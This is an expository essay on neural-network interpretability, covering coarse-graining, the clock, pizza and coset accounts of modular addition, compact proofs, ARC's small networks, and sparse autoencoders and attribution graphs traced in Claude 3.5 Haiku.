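Some successful summaries match concepts people already have. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) includes rule 184, a simple model of traffic. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. If we group the cells into pairs and count the cars in each pair, we can compute later counts from earlier counts alone. A count of zero corresponds to empty road, two to a traffic jam, and one mostly to flowing traffic.

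### Shortcuts in systems that seemed to have none

Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all possible black-and-white summaries of blocks of up to seven cells and found none that worked for these 16 rules. Blocks of seven have about 3.4 × 10^38 candidate summaries, but their program could rule out most of them in large groups. Nobody has proved that the 16 rules have no coarse-graining, and a larger block might work.

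The 240 successes include rules that some researchers had expected to be hopeless. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who classified the elementary rules, had conjectured that most of the complex-looking ones are computationally irreducible. In an irreducible system, the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to do about a million steps of work. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists struggle to model complex things. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that he was assuming people want every detail, when they usually want only coarse information.

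The reply is sound, but the examples behind it are weaker than one might expect from the number 240. Among the elementary rules, only rule 110 was known to be irreducible, because it can imitate any computer program. One of its coarse-grainings uses blocks of six cells and only reduces 64 possible states to 63. Another tracks only the sequence 01010, which rule 110 never produces, so the summary is blank in every row after the starting one. Its predictions for those rows are always correct but give almost no information about the system. Rule 146 has a far more informative coarse-graining, but nobody had proved that the rule is irreducible.

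The 2006 paper has a better example, a 14-state automaton that can simulate every other cellular automaton. Its designers had left some entries of its rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in suitably, they found a four-state summary that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them. So a system can be unpredictable in full detail and still have a simple, informative description at a coarser level. But that description won't necessarily answer the question someone cares about, and for a language model it may well not.

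### When most of the parameters hardly matter

Coarse-graining reduces the number of variables that describe a system's state. A theory can also become simpler because its behaviour depends on only a few combinations of its parameters. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this by asking how easily an observer could tell two versions of a model apart from their predictions. If the parameters change by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the difference d in the predictions is given by

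d² = Σ gᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of parameters, and the numbers gᵢⱼ form what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix. In some directions a small change makes d large, and Machta and colleagues call these combinations of parameters stiff. In others, which they call sloppy, even a large change makes hardly any difference.

One of their models describes a particle that hops along a line. Seven parameters give the chances that it stays put or moves up to three sites in either direction. After one step, all seven matter equally. After many steps, the distribution of particles depends mainly on three combinations of these parameters: the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and how fast they spread out.

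For example, suppose one particle stays put 60 per cent of the time and moves one or two sites left or right with a chance of 10 per cent each. Another stays put 80 per cent of the time and moves one or three sites left or right with a chance of 5 per cent each. An observer could easily tell them apart by watching single hops. But both have an average hop of zero and an average squared hop of one, so after 10,000 steps the probabilities of their positions follow nearly the same bell curve, with a typical distance of about 100 sites from the starting point.

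Machta and colleagues' other main model, of a magnet, had 13 parameters. As they observed fewer and fewer of its atoms, two combinations of parameters stayed important, one related to temperature and the other to the external magnetic field, while the rest became less important. They report a similar hierarchy in models from several sciences, including one of a neural network. In such models, estimating a very sloppy combination could take 10^10 times as much data as estimating the stiffest one.

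This is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand a network with billions of weights, because most of the exact values may not matter. *Invariance before structure* (2026) links the same kind of compression to the finding that networks with different designs and random starting weights often develop similar internal representations. But a stiff combination of weights may mix millions of them in proportions that don't correspond to any human concept. Machta and colleagues also found the hierarchy only when they observed collective behaviour. An experiment that measures parameters one at a time would not find it, and a researcher who studies a network one weight at a time could miss it too.

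### Are the patterns in the world or in the observer?

If several summaries of one system work, people have to choose among them, which might suggest that the abstractions exist only in the observer's mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for an intermediate view in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991). He was mainly interested in whether beliefs are real, but he began with pictures made of dots. Each picture has ten rows of 90 dots, in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones to form five black bars. A computer then added varying amounts of random noise to the pictures.

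Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, a shorter message could describe the bars and list the wrong dots. Each dot's position fits in ten bits, so the list takes 90 bits. Dennett's noisiest picture has so many exceptions that describing the bars saves nothing. He concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than copying it out, whether or not anyone finds that description.

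This makes the existence of a pattern a fact about the data, but observers can still choose which pattern to use. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of them has found the true pattern. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) expresses this trade-off with the same sum of two lengths that Wilkenfeld uses, but multiplies the length of the rule by a weight λ, which is larger for people who care more about simplicity, and so larger for Jones than for Brown.

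Dennett also discusses the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. In it, a group of five cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, although no individual cell moves. People who know about gliders can predict what large configurations will do without updating every cell. They have to add "provided nothing gets in the way", because stray cells can destroy a glider. This qualification is looser than the exact condition Israeli and Goldenfeld required. Descriptions of trained networks will probably need similarly loose qualifications.

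Dennett's criterion counts too many patterns as real. Almost any data set can be divided into pattern and noise in many ways, and a pattern would count even if it shortened the description of the data by only one bit. With a sufficiently contrived interpretation, one could also find a game of chess in a random arrangement of dots. Millhouse (2021) considers it unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes that a system contains a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. That would exclude the contrived chess game, because the program would have to contain the whole game and so would not be short. Neither proposal settles whether a network uses a pattern that researchers find in its activations. A pattern could be real in Dennett's sense and have no effect on the network's output.

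### Will training produce separable parts?

People design some systems to be hard to coarse-grain. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the bits in the string. Every part of the file affects every part of the string, so no partial summary of the file helps predict the string. Nobody designs neural networks this way, but ordinary training doesn't rule out a milder form of this mixing.

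Simon's argument about time gives little reason to expect separable parts in a trained network. He also described a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by blind trial takes about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Training is like opening the safe that clicks, because at every step it calculates, for each weight separately, which direction of change would reduce the error. It can improve billions of weights together, without finishing one stable unit before starting on the next. Training can therefore produce a network built like Tempus's watch, in which no part works without the others.

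The usual limits on interaction are also weaker inside a network. In most physical systems, things interact strongly only with their neighbours, and Simon pointed out that a person can hold only one conversation at a time. In a typical network layer, every unit can receive input of any strength from every unit in the previous layer. The layers of a language model are also linked because they all read from and write to the same list of numbers for each token. Simon had to make an exception for something similar in economics, because household consumption is strongly linked to most industries in an economy that is otherwise nearly decomposable.

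*Why We Care About Understanding* argues that people keep their models of the world short partly because they have to remember them, demonstrate them and pass them on. Without that pressure, the pursuit of accuracy can lead to what the paper calls opaque understanding, in which a vast model predicts well but is hard to explain or share. A neural network in training is under hardly any such pressure, because the people who train it usually reward it for its outputs and not for having internals that others can follow.

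The best reason for optimism is that many tasks have good intermediate abstractions, and a network may do better if it uses them. In the board game Othello, for example, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal next moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. The effect of a move doesn't depend on how the players reached the position either. The position is therefore an exact coarse-graining of the list of moves, in the sense of the equation above.

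Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves and found that its activations represented the board. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) treats this as a possible example of a network discovering a coarse-grained model, but says there is only weak evidence that the representation is responsible for the network's predictions. Even if the network relies on it, the representation is a summary of the activations and not necessarily a separate part of the network, because the weights that compute it could be thoroughly entangled with the rest.

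Developers can also change what training rewards, for example by penalising connections so that only the most useful ones remain. For ordinary networks, people can't tell from the theory how separable the parts will be, so they have to look inside particular networks. Small networks trained on a single mathematical task are the easiest to start with, because mathematicians already know which abstractions would suit the task.

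## Where has a mathematical idea made a network readable?

The best-studied example is a network that adds numbers modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Sums wrap around in a circle, like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 pairs, few enough to test a network on all of them.

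In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 per cent of these pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a list. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. The researchers wanted to explain this delayed improvement, known as grokking, which others had reported in 2022.

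The network has about 226,000 weights, based on the sizes Nanda and colleagues give. A table turns each input number into 128 values. An attention step then combines values from the two inputs, 512 neurons process the result, and a final step scores each of the 113 possible answers.

### Reading the weights as waves

Tom Lieberum, a member of the team, noticed that activations inside the network rose and fell at regular intervals as an input number increased. Fourier analysis breaks regular patterns like these into waves. Here, a wave of frequency k goes through k full cycles as the input runs from 0 to 113. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had any appreciable size in the table of input values, and later parts of the network used only five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

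Nanda then worked out from the weights what the network does with the waves. For one frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. To add a and b, the network goes through these steps:

1. It looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the same for b. Each pair of values gives a point on a circle, so every number becomes an angle.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, by two identities from school trigonometry:
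   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. It scores each candidate answer c by
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
   A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores from all five frequencies.

On a clock face, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and −0.5. For the sum 8 + 7, the first identity gives a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. This is the point at 90°, or 3 o'clock, and 3 is the remainder when 15 is divided by 12. The method needs no division because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started. In the scoring step, 3 gets 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and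 9 gets −1.

Several frequencies are necessary because a single frequency separates the answers poorly. With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answers score 99.8 per cent as much as the right one. But numbers that are close together at one frequency are usually far apart at another. If the network's five frequencies are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

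The identities hold for any angles, so the team had to show that this network uses them. They found that the final step uses almost nothing from the neurons except ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. They also removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss, which is the error that training is meant to reduce. Random guessing among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

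| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each using one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

This is strong evidence that the network depends on the five waves. Removing everything else improved the network's performance, so the rest was mostly noise. The account is less complete for individual neurons, since 79 of them did not fit a single-frequency formula well.

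The waves also explained grokking. The team removed them from copies of the network saved during training, which showed when the network began to rely on them. It built the wave mechanism gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as a pressure in training towards small weights removed the memorised answers. But the team could not predict when the jump would come.

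*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that training finds the waves through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some frequencies come to dominate because the random starting weights happen to favour them.

### The clock and the pizza

Other researchers soon found networks that did not fit this account. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called Nanda's algorithm the clock and compared two network designs on addition modulo 59. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. One design had fixed attention, which can only add the inputs, but it also learned the task.

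The network used a method called the pizza, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle. On a clock face, 8 and 7 add to 3, and their average lies in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add to 3, and their average lies directly opposite, at 45°. The averages of all pairs that add to 3 fall on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to find which line the average is closest to, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

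This method is weak on opposite numbers because they average to the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. A network using this method should therefore be less certain about pairs that are nearly opposite, and Zhong and colleagues saw this in the fixed-attention network. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent when they left it only one circle, and was 91 per cent with three circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

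Zhong and colleagues also compared how well the two formulas fit this network's scores. For each circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have taken 75 per cent as confirmation, and the same mistake is possible with any explanation that has not been tested against an alternative. The researchers also reported networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and some that did not arrange the numbers in circles at all.

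### One template for several algorithms

A similar dispute arose over other kinds of sum. A group is a collection of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing one operation from the collection. The turns of a clock hand form a group, as do the ways of rearranging a pack of cards. Fourier waves work for modular addition but not for every group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, therefore proposed a generalisation in which a network represents each operation as a matrix, or table of numbers, and combines operations by multiplying their matrices. Rotating a point on a circle is a simple case.

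Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and reported a different mechanism, in which the networks sorted the rearrangements into families called cosets. One family might contain all the rearrangements that move the top card to third place. Knowing several families that contain the answer can be enough to identify it.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that a version of this idea covers modular addition too. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a sum modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number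 from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10, so the sum is 10.

Because 113 is prime, the theorem can't split it up this way, but the network can do something close. A wave of frequency 14 repeats about every 8.07 numbers, so numbers 8 apart are at almost the same point of the wave. If the wave peaks at 0, a neuron that follows it responds strongly to 0, 8, 16 and 24, and weakly or not at all to 4 or 12. McCracken and colleagues call the set it responds to an approximate coset. Many answers are consistent with the response of one such neuron, but combining neurons with different frequencies rules out all but one.

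They proved that a few frequencies are enough, even if one picks them at random. Let n be the modulus, m the number of frequencies, ρ the required probability of success and δ the required lead of the right answer over every wrong one, per frequency. A sufficient condition is

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For an even chance of success and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough when n = 113, and eight when n = 12,769, which is 113 squared. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When McCracken and colleagues used the modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that match exact cosets.

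This account covers clocks, pizzas and deeper networks, partly because it is less specific. It leaves open how a network combines its waves, so a person can't use it to work out which pairs will be hard for a particular network, as they can with the pizza formula. McCracken and colleagues suspect that networks use approximate cosets for all groups, but they studied only modular addition and relied on Stander's results for rearrangements. They also found that a network without a trainable input table learns every possible frequency, and that adding such a table or another layer reduces these to a handful. They don't know why, and they find it troubling that such questions remain open about a task people understand so well.

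*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The researchers downloaded two networks that Zhong's team had published, one as a clock and the other as a pizza. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the numbers entering each group. Plotted as points, these numbers formed the flat disc of averages expected of a pizza in both networks, with two directions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

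The two teams were partly looking at different things. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the final scores and how they change with the inputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues emphasised the first layer of neurons. All these accounts of modular addition include the waves, and I trust that part much more than any particular explanation of how the network combines them. Someone who understood Nanda's network in 2023 had found the right variables but may have been wrong about some of the steps.

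### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A successful ablation (removing a part of the network) shows that the network can do without that part on the inputs tested. A proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggested judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network is accurate. One can always prove this by running the network on every possible input, which takes a long time and requires no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the cases.

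Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. The networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. They attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. They measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic it required.

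| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input, with no explanation | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three main paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the account of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Separating the paths cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shorter proof in the third row cut the computation by another factor of 16, but guaranteed much less. Between the last two rows, an additional piece of understanding doubled the guarantee for about the same amount of computation. With one other shortcut, a generic method of bounding errors guaranteed practically nothing, whereas a method tailored to the network guaranteed 63 per cent.

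An explanation with a guarantee of 70 per cent may be less than 30 per cent wrong. Every explanation leaves some small, patternless numbers in the weights unexplained. Researchers might set these to zero in an ablation, but a proof has to assume that they cause as much error as possible. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors compound from one part of the network to the next, until the proof may guarantee nothing even when the actual errors are small. They regard this as a key obstacle, and it is likely to be worse in networks with more layers.

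The method improves on Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding as compression in one respect, because the short description has to account for a particular network's behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it as a test that rewards both accuracy and simplicity, and cites later uses by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Yip and colleagues (2024) revisited modular addition and described the neurons as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up samples. But a computer checks the proofs, as with the four-colour theorem, so a short proof is only indirect evidence of human understanding.

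### Single behaviours in large models

Similar geometry has turned up inside large language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that several models represent whole numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. For ordinary addition, a circle is not enough, because 7 and 17 would land on the same point of a circle with ten positions. A helix adds a direction for size:

number a → (cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), a).

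On this curve, 7 and 17 have the same position around the coil but different heights, so a number's place on the curve encodes both its last digit and its rough size. The models' helices combine several circles with different periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add numbers using a version of the clock algorithm. If so, an idea from a toy network helped people recognise a mechanism in models that nobody had trained specifically to add.

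Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's language models decides where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than individual letters, so it has to work out how many characters are already on the line and whether the next word fits. If lines hold 80 characters and 74 are used, an eight-letter word has to go on the next line. The researchers found that the model represents the count as a position along a curve in its activations. The model compares the count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to another, and then takes the length of the next word into account.

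In both cases, a geometrical description replaced many separate activations with a few quantities that people can reason about. But each description explains a single behaviour, and both behaviours have a simple structure that was already known.

### Tiny networks that nobody fully understands

*AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests that even very small networks can be hard to explain. ARC is a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. The networks in the collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update a few internal values, called hidden units, after each number.

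The smallest network ARC discusses has two hidden units and ten parameters, and finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of two. In a hand-built version, if the list is x, y, with x positive, the first unit stores x. When y arrives, the first unit changes to y − x and the second to x − y, with any negative value replaced by zero. For the list 3, 5, the units end up as 2 and 0, and because the first unit is positive, the network outputs the first position. For 5, 3, they end up as 0 and 2, so the output is the second position.

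The trained version works almost the same way, but it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC could deduce this error rate from the weights without running any examples, whereas estimating it from random tests would have taken tens of thousands of runs. To decide whether this counts as full understanding, ARC adds up the bits of surprising fact that the explanation has to take from the weights. The total is about 40 here: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for some comparisons, and 22 for two near-equalities. An explanation qualifies if this total, plus any remaining surprise about the accuracy, is no more than the number of bits training needed to select the weights. ARC judges that this one plausibly qualifies.

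ARC thinks it has more or less understood a network with 32 parameters too. The next one it studied closely has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Researchers could read five of its units, including one that tracks the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and nobody at ARC could turn this partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC has challenged others to estimate the accuracy from the weights as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

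The researchers used what they had learned to build their own network with 22 hidden units, which reaches 99 per cent. They therefore understand the task well enough to beat the trained network at it, and they seem to pass Lillicrap and Kording's test of building a system directly. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to theirs. Building a working network shows that people understand one solution, which may not be the one that training found.

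The number of parameters can't be the only obstacle, because Nanda's network has about 500 times as many weights as the 432-parameter network, and people can say much more about how it works. Modular addition treats all numbers alike, so a few formulas describe what Nanda's network does with all 12,769 pairs. Researchers have not found a comparable idea for the 432-parameter network, and there may not be one. Extra width may even make a network easier to understand. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in wider networks came closer to each following a single wave. A very small network may have to use each unit for several purposes.

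The comparison is not entirely fair, because ARC asks for more. Nanda and colleagues identified a mechanism and tested it by intervention, but they did not deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, and some of its neurons remained unexplained, so their account might also fall short of ARC's standard. Size matters in ARC's own examples as well. The researchers could check every case for the ten-parameter network, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, so without a good abstraction even a slightly larger network becomes infeasible to analyze.

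ARC thinks fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. It now hopes to find an algorithm that produces such estimates automatically. People might then get reliable predictions about a network without following the reasoning behind them, and ARC doubts whether "interpretability" is the right word for that.

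## How far have named concepts explained large language models?

Researchers could understand networks that add numbers because mathematicians had already worked out Fourier analysis. There is no such theory for most of what a language model does, such as connecting Dallas with Texas. Researchers have therefore looked inside language models for features with ordinary names, such as "Texas" or "capital city", and tried to explain each answer by how these features affect one another.

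Research on named concepts in language models built on earlier work on image classifiers. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that separate a person's examples of a concept, such as stripes, from other images. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) labelled neurons with pictures of what they respond to, such as floppy ears, and combined neurons that tend to activate together into a few groups.

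### Why single neurons make poor units

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose a network gives each of three concepts its own mixture of the two activations:

dogs = (1, 0)
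taxes = (−0.5, 0.87)
rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a concept, a later unit multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. If a text is only about dogs, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for dogs is 1, and the sums for taxes and rain are −0.5, which become zero. If the text is about dogs and taxes, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). Dogs and taxes each get a reading of 0.5, and rain still gets zero. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is zero.

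So the network can fit three concepts into two neurons as long as they rarely all occur together. Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it reacts to all three, and would struggle to name it. Real models have thousands of activations per token, and a space with that many dimensions has far more directions that barely overlap than it has dimensions. Since any one piece of text involves only a tiny share of all possible topics, a model has a lot to gain from packing concepts this way.

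### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

A person who knew the three mixtures could undo the packing, but in a trained model nobody knows them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from examples, by rewriting the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. In the simplest version, it turns a list of activations x into feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. Each feature has a direction of length 1. The autoencoder multiplies every direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

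loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the activations are (−1, 1.73), which is twice the mixture for taxes. Here are three ways to describe them:

| Description | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
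| 1 × "first neuron, negative" + 1.73 × "second neuron" | 0 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 2 × "taxes" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.95 × "taxes" | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

One well-chosen direction incurs a smaller penalty than two neurons. Over many examples, this pushes the dictionary towards the directions that the model itself combines. But the third line has the lowest loss, although its value for the feature's strength is too low. So the penalty causes some reconstruction error even when the dictionary is perfect.

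A person or another language model has to name each feature the autoencoder finds, for example "taxes", by reading the passages in which the feature is most active. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used an autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and later work did the same for much larger models.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features shows what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a sparse-autoencoder feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own adjustment to account for, so a circuit made of such features soon becomes too large to handle. They instead used transcoders, which learn to imitate what a block of neurons does to its input, so that researchers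 can replace the neurons with the transcoder's features.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into a method for tracing how a model produces an individual answer. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. The researchers investigated which explanation was right in four stages.

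1. **The replacement model.** They trained a transcoder with 30 million features on Haiku. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty on active features. Putting these features in place of the neurons gives a replacement model. It keeps Haiku's attention steps, which move information between tokens.

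2. **The attribution graph.** For the Dallas prompt, they fixed the attention pattern at the values Haiku had used, and added a correction wherever the features failed to match Haiku's activations. With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

   contribution = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

For example, if a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. Each feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. The graph has a point for every active feature and an arrow for every contribution, and a program removes the points and arrows that matter least to the answer.

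3. **The supernodes.** A trimmed graph often still has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers therefore sorted related features into groups by hand and gave each group a name. They call these groups supernodes. In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" group activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

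4. **The interventions.** Up to this point, the graph describes the replacement model. To find out whether Haiku works the same way, the researchers changed activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features became weaker but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave answers that were not capitals.

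The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap should not produce California's capital if the model had only memorised the pair Dallas and Austin. For places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, which suggests that those features fit the circuit less well.

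The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the effects on the answer. The interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph up to that layer. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat changes in the model's answer as the most important test. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, although this doesn't show how much the grouping itself shapes the account.

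The two-step mechanism also appears outside Haiku. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later joined researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode to replicate and extend work with attribution graphs.

### What else the graphs revealed

The same method showed that Haiku sometimes prepares a rhyme in advance. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them there changed the last word, but suppressing them at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

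The model's arithmetic was less tidy than the schoolbook method. For 36 + 59, one path through the graph worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, another estimated the sum, and together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. They advise against reading too much into such numbers.

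Kantamneni and Tegmark explained addition in language models in terms of circles and a helix. Ameisen and colleagues consider that account complementary to their own, which uses named features, and describe those features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. But they found important features that don't fit a description in terms of waves, such as one for sums that begin with 9. The mathematical account is shorter, but the named features better show where the model departs from it.

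### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these the researchers believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. This is a subjective estimate, but as the method's developers they had little reason to make it too low.

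Other measurements show how much the features miss:

- **Matching the next token.** The team's largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong and those it predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so it was harder than a test on ordinary text. The figure doesn't apply to Haiku.
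- **Reconstruction error.** The error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token on average. For Haiku it was 21.7 per cent, with 235 active features.
- **Interventions.** One layer after an intervention, the effects in the corrected replacement model and in the original pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer.

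The corrections make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly on the prompt under study, but nobody can interpret them. A graph could therefore end in the right answer while an important part of the computation runs through a correction. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

Shrinking a graph to make it easier to read leaves out still more, just as Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs captured less. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 points had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the features account for everything feeding into the important points. The default setting produced a graph with 55 points and a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 points scored 0.58.

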